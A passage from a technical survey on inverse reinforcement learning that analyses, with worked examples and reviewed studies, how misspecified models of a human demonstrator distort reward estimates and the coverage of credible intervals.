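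These theorems assume a single best-fitting value. In a gridworld, many rewards fit equally well because they differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour. The argument therefore applies to what demonstrations can reveal about the reward, such as the difference in reward between two squares. An interval that mostly reflects the prior can keep good coverage even if the demonstrator model is badly wrong. In the 100-world test by Bajgar and colleagues, the demonstrations barely narrowed most intervals, so a demonstrator who broke the Boltzmann rule would probably have lowered coverage very little.

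### A demonstrator with the wrong β

A demonstrator repeatedly chooses between left and right. The reward for right is higher by d = 1 and the demonstrator's β is 1, so it goes right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%. The learner assumes β = 2 and has a flat prior on d. Its model predicts 73.1% when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}} = 0.731, \quad\text{that is, when } d = 0.5$$

so the closest-fitting difference is half the true one.

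After n choices, the posterior for d is approximately normal. Its centre is half the log odds of the observed frequency, which is 0.5 on average. Its standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n \times 0.731 \times 0.269}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{0.197\,n}}$$

Dividing the bias of 0.5 by this standard deviation gives the standardised bias, b = √(0.197n). The centre also varies from one set of demonstrations to the next, with the same standard deviation. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so its coverage is

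$$\Phi(1.645 - b) - \Phi(-1.645 - b)$$

| Choices | Standardised bias | Typical 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | −0.09 to 1.09 | 60% |
| 25 | 2.22 | 0.13 to 0.87 | 28% |
| 100 | 4.43 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.3% |

(The normal approximation is rough for 10 choices. There is a 4% chance that the demonstrator goes right every time, and a flat prior then gives no finite interval.)

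The learner still identifies the better action. A typical posterior puts about 99% probability on right being better after 25 choices, and almost 100% after 100 choices. A robot that goes right has no regret, so a bound on its regret holds even though the interval for d almost always misses the true value.

Checking the learner's predictions against behaviour wouldn't expose the error, because a difference of 0.5 with β = 2 predicts exactly the right frequency. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) make the same point about scientific simulators in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*. A model that is well specified in the usual statistical sense, meaning that some parameter value reproduces the data, can still give biased estimates of a parameter with a real-world meaning.

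### A demonstrator who sometimes acts at random

Now let the true difference be 2 and let the learner know that β = 1. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule 80% of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. It goes right with probability 0.8 × 88.1% + 10%, or 80.5%. The learner attributes the extra mistakes to a smaller difference in reward:

$$d = \ln\frac{0.805}{0.195} = 1.42$$

The bias is 0.58 and the posterior's standard deviation after n choices is 1/√(0.157n), so the bias is about 0.23√n standard deviations. Coverage falls from 68% after 25 choices to 25% after 100. The learner again correctly concludes that right is better, typically with a probability above 99% after 25 choices.

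In Brown and Niekum's noise test, where the learner couldn't shrink all the rewards together, the regret bounds could fail as well.

In both examples, the squared standardised bias is close to 2nK, where K is the divergence at the true reward. As a rough rule, the intervals are therefore safe only if K is much smaller than 1/n. A model that gives a 77.5% probability to an action the demonstrator takes 73% of the time has a K of about 0.005. Its coverage falls from about 86% after 25 choices to 74% after 100 and 6% after 1,000.

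### When the width is wrong too

So far the intervals have had the right width but the wrong centre. The width was right because the choices were independent and the closest-fitting reward reproduced their frequencies exactly. In general, a wrong model can also give the wrong width.

Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, compare the spread of the posterior with the spread of its centre over repeated data sets. For one unknown number and a large n, the two variances are

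$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nH}, \qquad \text{variance of the centre} \approx \frac{J}{nH^2}$$

H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the closest-fitting value, with its sign reversed. J is the variance of the sum of the scores of all n actions, divided by n, where an action's score is the slope of its log-likelihood at that same value. If the model is right, J equals H and the variances agree. With several unknowns, H and J are matrices and the variance of the centre becomes H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because J lies between two copies of H⁻¹.

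The intervals are too narrow if J is larger than H and too wide if J is smaller. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that both can happen. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) states that this mismatch can move coverage arbitrarily far from the nominal rate, even when the wrong model can identify the quantity of interest.

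A habit is enough to produce the wrong width. Take the two-action demonstrator with d = 1 and β = 1, and let the learner know β. At each step, the demonstrator repeats its last action with probability 50% and otherwise makes a fresh Boltzmann choice. It still goes right 73.1% of the time, so the closest-fitting difference is the true one. But actions k steps apart have a correlation of 0.5ᵏ, and

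$$\frac{J}{H} = 1 + 2\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots) = 3$$

The learner treats the choices as independent, so its intervals are too narrow by a factor of √3. Coverage is about 66% and stays there as n grows. If the demonstrator tends to alternate instead, with a correlation of −1/3 between neighbouring actions, J/H is 1/2 and coverage is 98%.

Trajectories can produce this problem even without habits. Under a correct model, the score averages to zero in every state whatever happened before, so the scores of successive steps are uncorrelated. Under a wrong model, the score may average to zero only over all states together, with a positive average in some regions of the grid and a negative one in others. A demonstrator who spends many steps in one region produces a long run of errors in the same direction, so fifty steps along one path may provide much less information than the learner assumes.

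### What the remedies correct

| Remedy | Corrects the width? | Corrects the bias? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring β jointly | For uncertainty about β | Only if something fixes the reward's scale | A prior on β that covers the true value |
| Tempering the likelihood | Yes, for one quantity at a time | No | A well-chosen power |
| Sandwich widths | Yes | No | Many independent trajectories |
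| Recalibration on known cases | Yes | Yes, in similar cases | Demonstrations with known rewards |

Suppose the learner infers β jointly with d, using a prior for β that is independent of the product βd and puts 90% of its probability between 0.5 and 4. In the first example, the choices determine only βd, which is 1. With unlimited choices, the 90% interval for d therefore runs from 1/4 to 1/0.5, or from 0.25 to 2. It contains the true value of 1, but it never gets narrower. If the experimenter draws β from the same prior, the test is matched again and coverage is 90% on average.

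The learner can't find β until something fixes the scale of the rewards. For example, the experimenter could add 100 choices between options whose rewards are known to differ by 1. These choices would determine β to within about 0.37, and the learner could use that estimate to interpret the others.

Knowing the scale doesn't help if the Boltzmann rule itself is wrong. Suppose the demonstrator who acts at random 20% of the time faces two separate decisions, with reward differences of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the learner infers differences of 0.78 and 2.05. Changing β multiplies both estimates by the same number, so their ratio stays at 2.6 instead of 4. This can reverse a comparison between policies. Choosing the better option 10 percentage points more often in the large decision adds 0.40 to expected reward, while choosing it 30 points more often in the small one adds 0.30. The learner estimates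 these gains at 0.205 and 0.233, so it ranks the second improvement higher.

The learner could also infer the rate of random actions, but there are limits to how much of the demonstrator model it can learn this way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for jointly simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the behavioural model from a single data set.

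Tempering the likelihood means raising it to a power below 1, so that each demonstration counts for less. This is different from assuming a lower β. In the first example, the tempered likelihood still peaks at d = 0.5, but the posterior is wider.

Tempering would restore 90% coverage only with a power of about 0.22 after 25 choices, 0.083 after 100 and 0.012 after 1,000. The 100 choices would then count as 8 and the 1,000 as 12. The effective number of choices would never exceed about 14, however many the learner observed. The typical interval after 100 choices would run from −0.14 to 1.14, so it would no longer show which action is better, although the original posterior identified it correctly. Choosing the power also requires knowing the size of the bias, and anyone who knew that could correct the estimate directly.

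Tempering makes more sense when only the width is wrong. For the demonstrator with a habit, a power of 1/3 gives correct coverage at every large n. But different quantities may need different powers. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) multiplies a calibrated power by factors from 0.25 to 4, using 1,000 observations and a deliberately wrong statistical model. Smaller powers made the intervals conservative, and larger ones led to severe undercoverage. The parameter for interactions between variables was generally more sensitive to the power than the others. In a gridworld, the reward of a square the demonstrator crossed often might need stronger tempering than the reward of a square it crossed once.

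**Sandwich widths.** One can also estimate J from the data and build it into the posterior. Frazier and colleagues replace the log-likelihood with

$$-\frac{1}{2n}\; m(\theta)^{\top}\, W(\theta)^{-1}\, m(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the unknown parameters, m is the summed score and W is an estimate of its covariance divided by n. A candidate fits well if its summed score is close to zero relative to the usual variation of that sum. The resulting intervals have the right width for large n, with or without a correct model, and the method doesn't need second derivatives. *Variational bagging* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by resampling the data.

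"Right" here means that 90% intervals contain the closest-fitting value 90% of the time, which is how Frazier and colleagues define calibration. Calibration in this sense doesn't help if the closest-fitting value is wrong. Suppose the demonstrator has both the habit and a β that the learner overestimates by a factor of two. After 100 choices, ordinary 90% intervals contain the true difference 5% of the time, and sandwich intervals contain it 18% of the time. After 400 choices, sandwich intervals contain it less than 0.1% of the time.

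The formula can also be impossible to apply in small gridworld tests. Allowing for dependence within trajectories means estimating W from the differences between trajectories. With five trajectories and 64 unknown rewards, this estimate has a rank of at most five, so it doesn't have the inverse that the formula requires. The learner would need many more trajectories, or a reward that depends on only a few features.

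**Recalibration on known cases.** If the demonstrations don't reveal a bias, only outside information can correct it. Ruhlmann and colleagues train an approximate posterior on plentiful simulations, then use a small set of real or high-quality cases with known parameters to learn a transformation that moves the approximate draws towards the correct posterior. The user doesn't need to know what is wrong with the simulator.

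For inverse reinforcement learning, a known case would be a demonstration by someone whose reward the experimenter assigned. In the first example, such cases would show that the learner's estimates are half the true differences, and the learner could double them. But the right correction can depend on the size of the difference. For the demonstrator who acts at random 20% of the time, the learner must multiply its estimate by 1.3 when the true difference is 1 and by almost 2 when it is 4, so calibrating on small differences would give the wrong correction for large ones. This approach also assumes that people make the same mistakes when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own, which seems doubtful for goals they care about.

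### How much damage a small error can do

Theorists have reached quite different conclusions about small errors in the demonstrator model, largely because they assume different things and measure the damage differently.

Skalse and Abate (2023) ask whether a learner with unlimited data is guaranteed to infer a reward with the right optimal policies when any reward function is allowed. For a learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule, the guarantee holds if and only if, in each state, the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A demonstrator who acts at random 20% of the time meets this condition, which is why the learner keeps identifying the better action. A demonstrator who usually prefers a small nearby reward to a larger distant one doesn't meet it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the inferred differences have the right size, so it gives no assurance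 about intervals.

The guarantee disappears if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. In a 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means that the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 means that the rewards are unrelated. They prove that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities leads the learner to infer a reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. In 2023, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies.

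This happens because large rewards and penalties can nearly cancel. Suppose a detour gives a reward of 93 now and a penalty of 100 one step later, while the direct route gives nothing. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 93 − 90 = 3, and with γ = 0.95 it is worth 93 − 95 = −2. A demonstrator who discounts at 0.9 prefers the detour. A learner who assumes the demonstrator discounts at 0.95 concludes that the detour is worth 3 at 0.95, when its true value there is −2.

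The example for transition probabilities uses rewards that depend on where a move lands. On a slippery grid, an attempt to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for all three. The demonstrator's behaviour therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, but on a grid without slipping, the first penalises going right and the second favours it.

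These are worst cases, and a prior can make them rare. If the immediate and delayed payments have independent normal priors with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.95 reverses the preference between the detour and the direct route in fewer than 1% of worlds. Restricting the reward to depend only on the current square rules out the slippery-grid example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions may avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restrictions.

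Credible intervals can have poor coverage even when the wrong discount factor rarely reverses the learner's preference between routes. If the delayed payment is 1, the wrong discount factor shifts the estimated value of the detour by 0.05. When the demonstrator has β = 1 and is nearly indifferent, the posterior's standard deviation is about 2/√n, which falls to 0.05 after 1,600 choices. The error hardly affects coverage after 100 choices, but after 16,000 choices coverage is about 6%, even though the learner almost always prefers the right route.

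Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous demonstrator model, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee a small error after a small change in behaviour. Two opposite rewards can both be so weak that the demonstrator acts almost at random under either. Requiring rewards of a fixed size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. In the two-action example with β = 1, a reward difference of 0.01 makes the demonstrator go right 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.25%, the learner infers a difference of −0.03. After 100,000 choices, its posterior puts almost all its probability on the wrong sign. Acting on that sign loses only 0.01 of reward per choice, but it is a complete failure by the theorem's measure because the ranking is reversed.

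### An adversarial demonstrator and a linear bound

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one pessimistic and one optimistic result. Both are about the maximum-likelihood reward, not a posterior over rewards.

The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take.

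The proof fixes the demonstrations, then constructs the demonstrator by raising the probability density in tiny regions around the recorded actions. If the demonstrator acted again, its new actions would almost never fall in those regions, so Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to matter in practice.

A coverage test is largely immune to it, because the experimenter chooses the demonstrator first and then generates the demonstrations. Pinsker's inequality, a general result that limits how differently two close distributions can treat any event, makes this precise. If K is now the divergence averaged over the prior and the visited states, replacing the assumed demonstrator with the real one can change the average coverage of an exact posterior by at most

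$$\sqrt{\frac{nK}{2}}$$

With 25 actions and K = 0.0002, the bound is 5 percentage points, so 90% intervals have at least 85% coverage. The bound holds for continuous actions and doesn't require the reward to be identifiable. As n grows with K fixed, the bound becomes useless and the posterior concentrates on the closest-fitting reward.

The optimistic theorem limits the error in the inferred reward parameters:

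$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,K(\theta^*)$$

Here θ\* is the true parameter vector and θ̃ the inferred one. The constant c comes from the assumption that both the true and the assumed action probabilities are strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. In the first two-action example, if d is restricted to between 0 and 1, c is 0.197 and K is 0.083. The theorem's upper bound on the squared error is then 0.84, and the actual squared error is 0.25.

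Hong and colleagues also assume that the true reward is the unique best fit to the recorded demonstrations under the true model. This assumption leaves out sampling error, so the bound is zero when the learner's model is correct, even though any estimate from finite data has some error. The theorem is best understood as a limit on the bias. A better demonstrator model guarantees a smaller bound on the bias, but it doesn't guarantee coverage, because the bias stays the same as n grows while the interval shrinks around the biased estimate.

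Log-concavity can fail in simple worlds. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is optimal if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Seeing the demonstrator go up therefore supports two separate ranges of the parameter, and a small error in the demonstrator model could shift much of the posterior from one range to the other.

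Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave this condition mostly unexamined and that a unique best-fitting reward rarely exists. They also criticise the use of squared distance, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite order. The lack of uniqueness explains much of the disagreement. If a change in the reward doesn't affect behaviour, the log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Skalse and Abate's examples use such changes. The optimistic theorem excludes these cases, so it doesn't contradict theirs.

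Even where the bound applies, it can be very loose. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that K is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest absolute reward, and γ̃ and γ\* are the assumed and the true discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, this gives 80. The wrong β in the two-action example produced a K of only 0.083, and that was enough to destroy coverage within 100 choices. The formula shows that the divergence vanishes as the discount factors converge, but it can't tell a user whether an interval is reliable.

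### Why a wrong temperature costs little regret

In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published a bound for the case where only β is wrong. If the demonstrator's coefficient is β and the learner assumes β̃, the inferred reward approaches β/β̃ times the true one. The resulting regret is at most proportional to

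$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\tilde\beta} - 1\right)^2$$

This factor is about 0.8% if the learner's β is 10% too high and 2.8% if it is 20% too high. Villin and colleagues add, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the rescaled reward is close enough to the true one, and that the demonstrator values randomness in its own choices. Its measure of regret includes the same bonus for randomness, which is why a wrong β causes any regret at all. Skalse and Abate found that rescaling a reward doesn't change how policies rank by ordinary return. But a robot that balances reward against randomness will act too randomly if it underestimates the reward. In the first two-action example, it would go right 73% of the time, like the demonstrator, when it should do so 88% of the time.

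The error in the reward is proportional to the mismatch, not to its square, so intervals for the reward lose coverage long before the regret becomes large. If the learner assumes β = 1.1 and the truth is 1, the standardised bias in the two-action example is a tenth of what it was for β = 2, so any given loss of coverage takes 100 times as many choices. Coverage is 87% after 100 choices, 60% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000, but the limit on the regret from the wrong β does not change.

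## Tests with systematically biased demonstrators

A learner that treats a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational can end up with a posterior worse than its prior. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this in simulations with known rewards. They measured log loss instead of coverage, and other researchers who simulate biases measure squared error or regret. These results suggest that credible intervals often miss the true reward, but they don't give the rate.

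### Biases as changes to one equation

A rational demonstrator can work out how good each state is by repeating the Bellman update until the values stop changing:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this update. A parameter sets the strength of the bias.

| Bias | Change to the update | Example |
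|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A weighted average over actions replaces the maximum | The demonstrator sometimes takes a worse action |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities are raised to the power n and rescaled | With n = 2, an 80% chance of moving as intended looks like 97% |
| Optimism | Each probability is multiplied by e^(ω × value of the outcome) and rescaled | With ω = 1, an even chance of 4 or 0 looks like a 98% chance of 4 |
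| Loss aversion | A gain r counts as ln(1 + r), a loss as −c ln(1 + \|r\|) | With c = 2, a gain of 4 counts as 1.6 and a loss of 4 as −3.2 |
| Duration neglect | The best single moment replaces the sum | Rewards of 0, 0, 4 beat rewards of 3, 3, 3 |
| Myopic discounting | γ is lower | With γ = 0.5, a reward of 4 that is five steps away counts as 0.125 |
| Short horizon | The update runs only h times | With h = 4, a reward on the sixth step doesn't count |
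| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) replaces r + γV | With k = 0.1, a reward of 10 counts as 5 one step earlier and 3.3 two steps earlier |

(Under the hyperbolic formula, large rewards lose value faster than small ones. With k = 0.1, a reward of 1 still counts as 0.91 one step earlier.)

The main test uses 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions. Each action leads to one of two possible next states, and γ is 0.99. Three states each have an unknown reward with four possible levels, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The learner sees 3, 15 or 30 steps and updates its posterior exactly, which rules out errors from approximate sampling. The reported statistics are consistent with 89,600 trajectories for each type of demonstrator, from 20 worlds, 64 true reward functions, seven starting states and ten repeats.

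Chan and colleagues compared a learner that modeled the demonstrator's bias correctly with one that assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality raised the log loss much more than any difference between the biases did. In some cases the learner would have done better by keeping its prior than by updating on the demonstrations. The wrong assumption also made the learner perform much worse in a driving simulator.

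### A myopic demonstrator on a frozen lake

In one example, a five-by-five grid of ice has a hole with a penalty of 10 and two squares with rewards between 0 and 4. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. A myopic demonstrator that plans at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer reward because the other is too far away for it to consider. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take this path only if the nearer reward was not much smaller than the farther one, so the learner concludes that the farther reward is small.

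In a simplified version of this choice, the near reward arrives on the third step and the far one on the sixth, with γ = 0.9 and no slipping. The near reward is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and the far one is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 20 equally likely combinations. The demonstrator always goes to the near reward. If the true rewards are 1 and 4, the near one is worth 0.81 after discounting and the far one 2.36. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 would choose the near one about once in 5.5 million times, so the learner practically rules out the true rewards after seeing a single choice.

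A learner that modeled the short horizon would get no information from this choice, because the demonstrator makes it under all 20 combinations. Its posterior would equal its prior, with a log loss of ln 20, or about 3.0.

### What log loss says about coverage

With a finite list of candidate rewards, the counterpart of a 90% interval is a 90% set, which collects the most probable rewards until they hold at least 90% of the posterior probability. Such a set can miss the truth only if the truth has a probability of 0.1 or less. Every miss therefore has a log loss of at least ln 10, or 2.30, and it follows that

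$$\text{share of misses} \le \frac{\text{average log loss}}{2.30}$$

An average log loss of 0.5 guarantees that 90% sets cover the true reward at least 78% of the time, but a high log loss guarantees much less. A uniform prior over 64 rewards scores ln 64, or 4.16, and its 90% set contains 58 of the 64 rewards, so its coverage is 91%. A posterior that always gave the true reward a probability of 1/64 and put the rest on one wrong reward would also score 4.16, but its coverage would be 0%. With 64 candidates, only a log loss of at least ln 630, or 6.45, proves that a particular 90% set missed the true reward.

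Averages are harder to interpret because log loss has no upper limit, so a few disastrous trials can dominate them. The table shows both measures for the lake example, averaged over the 20 possible truths.

| What the learner does | Choices seen | Average log loss | Coverage of the 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the prior | Any number | 3.0 | 90% |
| Assumes β = 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 70% |
| Assumes β = 10 | 10 | 21.8 | 60% |
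| Assumes β = 1 | 1 | 3.1 | 80% |
| Assumes β = 1 | 10 | 6.0 | 35% |

With β = 10, observing nine more choices makes the log loss almost five times as large but lowers coverage by only 10 percentage points. Most of the loss comes from three combinations of a small near reward and a large far one, which the 90% set had already missed after one choice.

After ten choices, the learner that assumes β = 1 has a much lower log loss than the one that assumes β = 10, but also much lower coverage, so which learner is better depends on the measure. The β = 1 learner assumes frequent mistakes. Under that assumption, ten identical choices suggest that the near reward is far better, and the learner's set shrinks to seven combinations. With β = 10, even a small advantage would explain ten identical choices, so the learner keeps more combinations.

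A log loss worse than the prior's therefore shows that the learner sometimes gives the true reward a very low probability, but not how often its 90% sets miss that reward. Chan and colleagues computed the whole posterior over the 64 rewards in each trial, so they could have calculated a coverage rate by counting the trials in which the 90% set contained the true reward. The precision of that rate would depend mostly on the number of worlds, which was 20, because trajectories in the same world share a map.

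### How much of the damage comes from β

In these tests, the learner with the wrong model always assumed β = 10, so overestimating the demonstrator's rationality may explain part of the damage. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested estimating β first. The researchers gave the demonstrator four known rewards, asked for feedback five times on each, and chose the β that fitted best. The learner then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

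The fitted β led to better reward inference than a default of 1, even when the demonstrators had systematic biases, and also did so in a study with real people. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when no good estimate is available.

Their main measure is the regret of the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward, so the advice may not carry over to coverage. In the lake example, a robot that plans with γ = 0.9 goes to the near reward whether it assumed β = 1 or β = 10, so its regret is the same. But after ten choices its coverage is 35% in one case and 60% in the other.

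Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a learner becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. Their proof compares β = 0 with the limit of a very large β, but confidence doesn't have to rise steadily in between. After ten choices in the lake example, a learner with β = 1 is more confident than one with β = 10. The entropies of their posteriors are 2.07 and 2.63, compared with 3.00 for the prior.

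### The right bias with the wrong strength

A learner rarely has an exact measure of how myopic or optimistic a demonstrator is. Chan and colleagues therefore tested a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong parameter value. In many cases, it still did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

The learner again did better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the wrong kind of myopia, either a low discount factor for a demonstrator with a short horizon or the reverse. The assumed bias only has to predict roughly the same behaviour as the real one. In the lake example, a learner that assumes γ = 0.5 and β = 10 gives a probability of at least 78% to the demonstrator choosing the near reward under each of the 20 combinations. After one choice, its coverage is 90% and its log loss is 3.0, the same as for the prior.

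Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found a similar pattern with demonstrators who were still learning the task. Their demonstrator starts out knowing nothing about the frozen lake and updates its Q-value estimates after every trajectory. The reward learner considers 25 candidate rewards, so the true reward starts with a probability of 4%. When the reward learner wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour never changes, the average probability of the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced demonstrator as a beginner, was about as harmful.

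With 181 trajectories, a posterior usually concentrates on a few candidate rewards. If nearly all the probability was on a single reward in each run, an average of about 4% means that coverage was also about 4%. The same average could in principle come from a posterior that is still as broad as the prior, which would have good coverage.

Giles and Chan's learner recovered much of the loss when it knew that the demonstrator was improving, even with the wrong parameter for that improvement. For a demonstrator in the middle of the range, it gave the true reward an average probability of at least 20% under most of the parameter values it could assume. Early trajectories did the most damage under the wrong model, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording their demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) continues this line of work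 with weaker assumptions about how the demonstrator learns.

One could also learn the bias from data instead of choosing it from a list. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned so much less accurately than an exact method that the lost accuracy outweighed the gain.

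### Biases that reveal more than rationality

If the learner knows the bias, a biased demonstrator can be more informative than a rational one. In the random worlds, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than perfect rationality, and the advantage grew with the number of steps.

A rational demonstrator often behaves the same way under different rewards. On the frozen lake, it walks around the hole to a reward of 4 whether the other reward is 1 or 0. A demonstrator that plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is 1, so its path reveals whether that reward is 1 or 0. Boltzmann noise can also help distinguish rewards. If one action has a reward of 1, 2 or 3 and the other has 0, a rational demonstrator always takes the first. With β = 1, a noisy one takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so enough choices reveal the reward.

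The most informative settings can be unrealistic. For the illusion of control, the best setting after 30 steps was n = 0.1, which is the opposite of that bias. A demonstrator with n = 0.1 treats an outcome with a 90% chance as if it had a 55% chance.

These comparisons concern sharpness, meaning how small the 90% sets are. The coverage guarantee holds as long as the learner knows the bias, and a more informative bias only makes the sets smaller.

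The driving test shows that log loss gives little information about coverage when there are few candidates. A car merges between two others, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping to a target speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. The learner knows the planning horizon.

| Planning horizon | Log loss (prior: 1.386) | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Return from the estimate (optimum: 1) |
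|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a separate method that returns a single estimate of the weights. Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights, so it probably looks better here than it would in practice.

With a horizon of 7, the driver behaved similarly under all four weights, so the learner inferred almost nothing. With shorter horizons, the driver overtook by leaving the road when speed mattered enough. The log losses closely match this description. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, the learner always has two equally likely candidates left, and its log loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the average is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. In all these cases the 90% set would contain every candidate that fits the behaviour, so its coverage would be 100% even though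 the log losses differ by a factor of two.

### Varying the strength of a bias

Besides proving their theorems on sensitivity, Hong and colleagues ran experiments in which they increased a demonstrator's bias step by step. In three gridworlds, the demonstrator could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Lava trapped the demonstrator if it stepped there, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner was given every reward except the goal's, which it had to infer.

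One group of demonstrators underestimated how often moves go wrong and headed for the goal along dangerous routes. Another discounted the future too strongly and preferred the waypoint. In both groups, the squared error of the inferred reward rose with the gap between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's model, and small gaps led to small errors. This gap predicted the error better than the strength of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour more in some worlds than in others.

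The second task was Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push the lander sideways, and others had not finished training. Again, small differences in behaviour led to small errors.

Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. These people generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner modelled the pilot as a mixture of near-optimal piloting and the trained network, and the error in the inferred position fell as the network's share of the mixture grew. This evidence is useful because the behaviour comes from people and the experimenters know the true goal. But the network combines all ten people into one pilot, so the test can't measure how the error varies from person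 to person.

All these experiments measure the error of a single best estimate. A small error is good when the goal is to land a robot near the pad, but with 10,000 observations a posterior can be so narrow that the same error makes its credible intervals miss the true reward.

No published study appears to vary the strength of a demonstrator's bias and count how often credible intervals contain the true reward. Chan and colleagues vary the strength and compute posteriors, but they report log loss instead of this count. Hong and colleagues vary the strength but do not compute posteriors. Bajgar and colleagues count how often the intervals contain the true reward, but only for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

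A calculation using the near and far rewards from the lake example can indicate what such a study might find. The learner knows that the near reward is 1 and has a flat prior on the far reward, which is actually 2. The demonstrator now follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 but discounts the future more than the learner assumes (γ = 0.9).

| Demonstrator's γ | Closest-fitting far reward | Coverage after 25 choices | Coverage after 100 choices |
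|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.88 | 1.85 | 87% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 1.65 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.80 | 1.40 | 45% | 3% |

These figures use a normal approximation. A mild bias reduces coverage only slightly after 25 choices, but with γ = 0.85 the 90% interval misses the true reward about two times in three after 100 choices. Existing methods are enough to produce a simulated version of this table with several biases and a map.

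Experiments with real people can test whether a model of a bias predicts behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps that a person looks ahead depend on the situation. The share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people driving on a simulated motorway. Nobody knows these people's true rewards, so the improvement can't show whether an interval would contain them. Although the predictions improved, the rewards inferred with limited foresight were consistent with those from the standard method.

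### Options the demonstrator never considered

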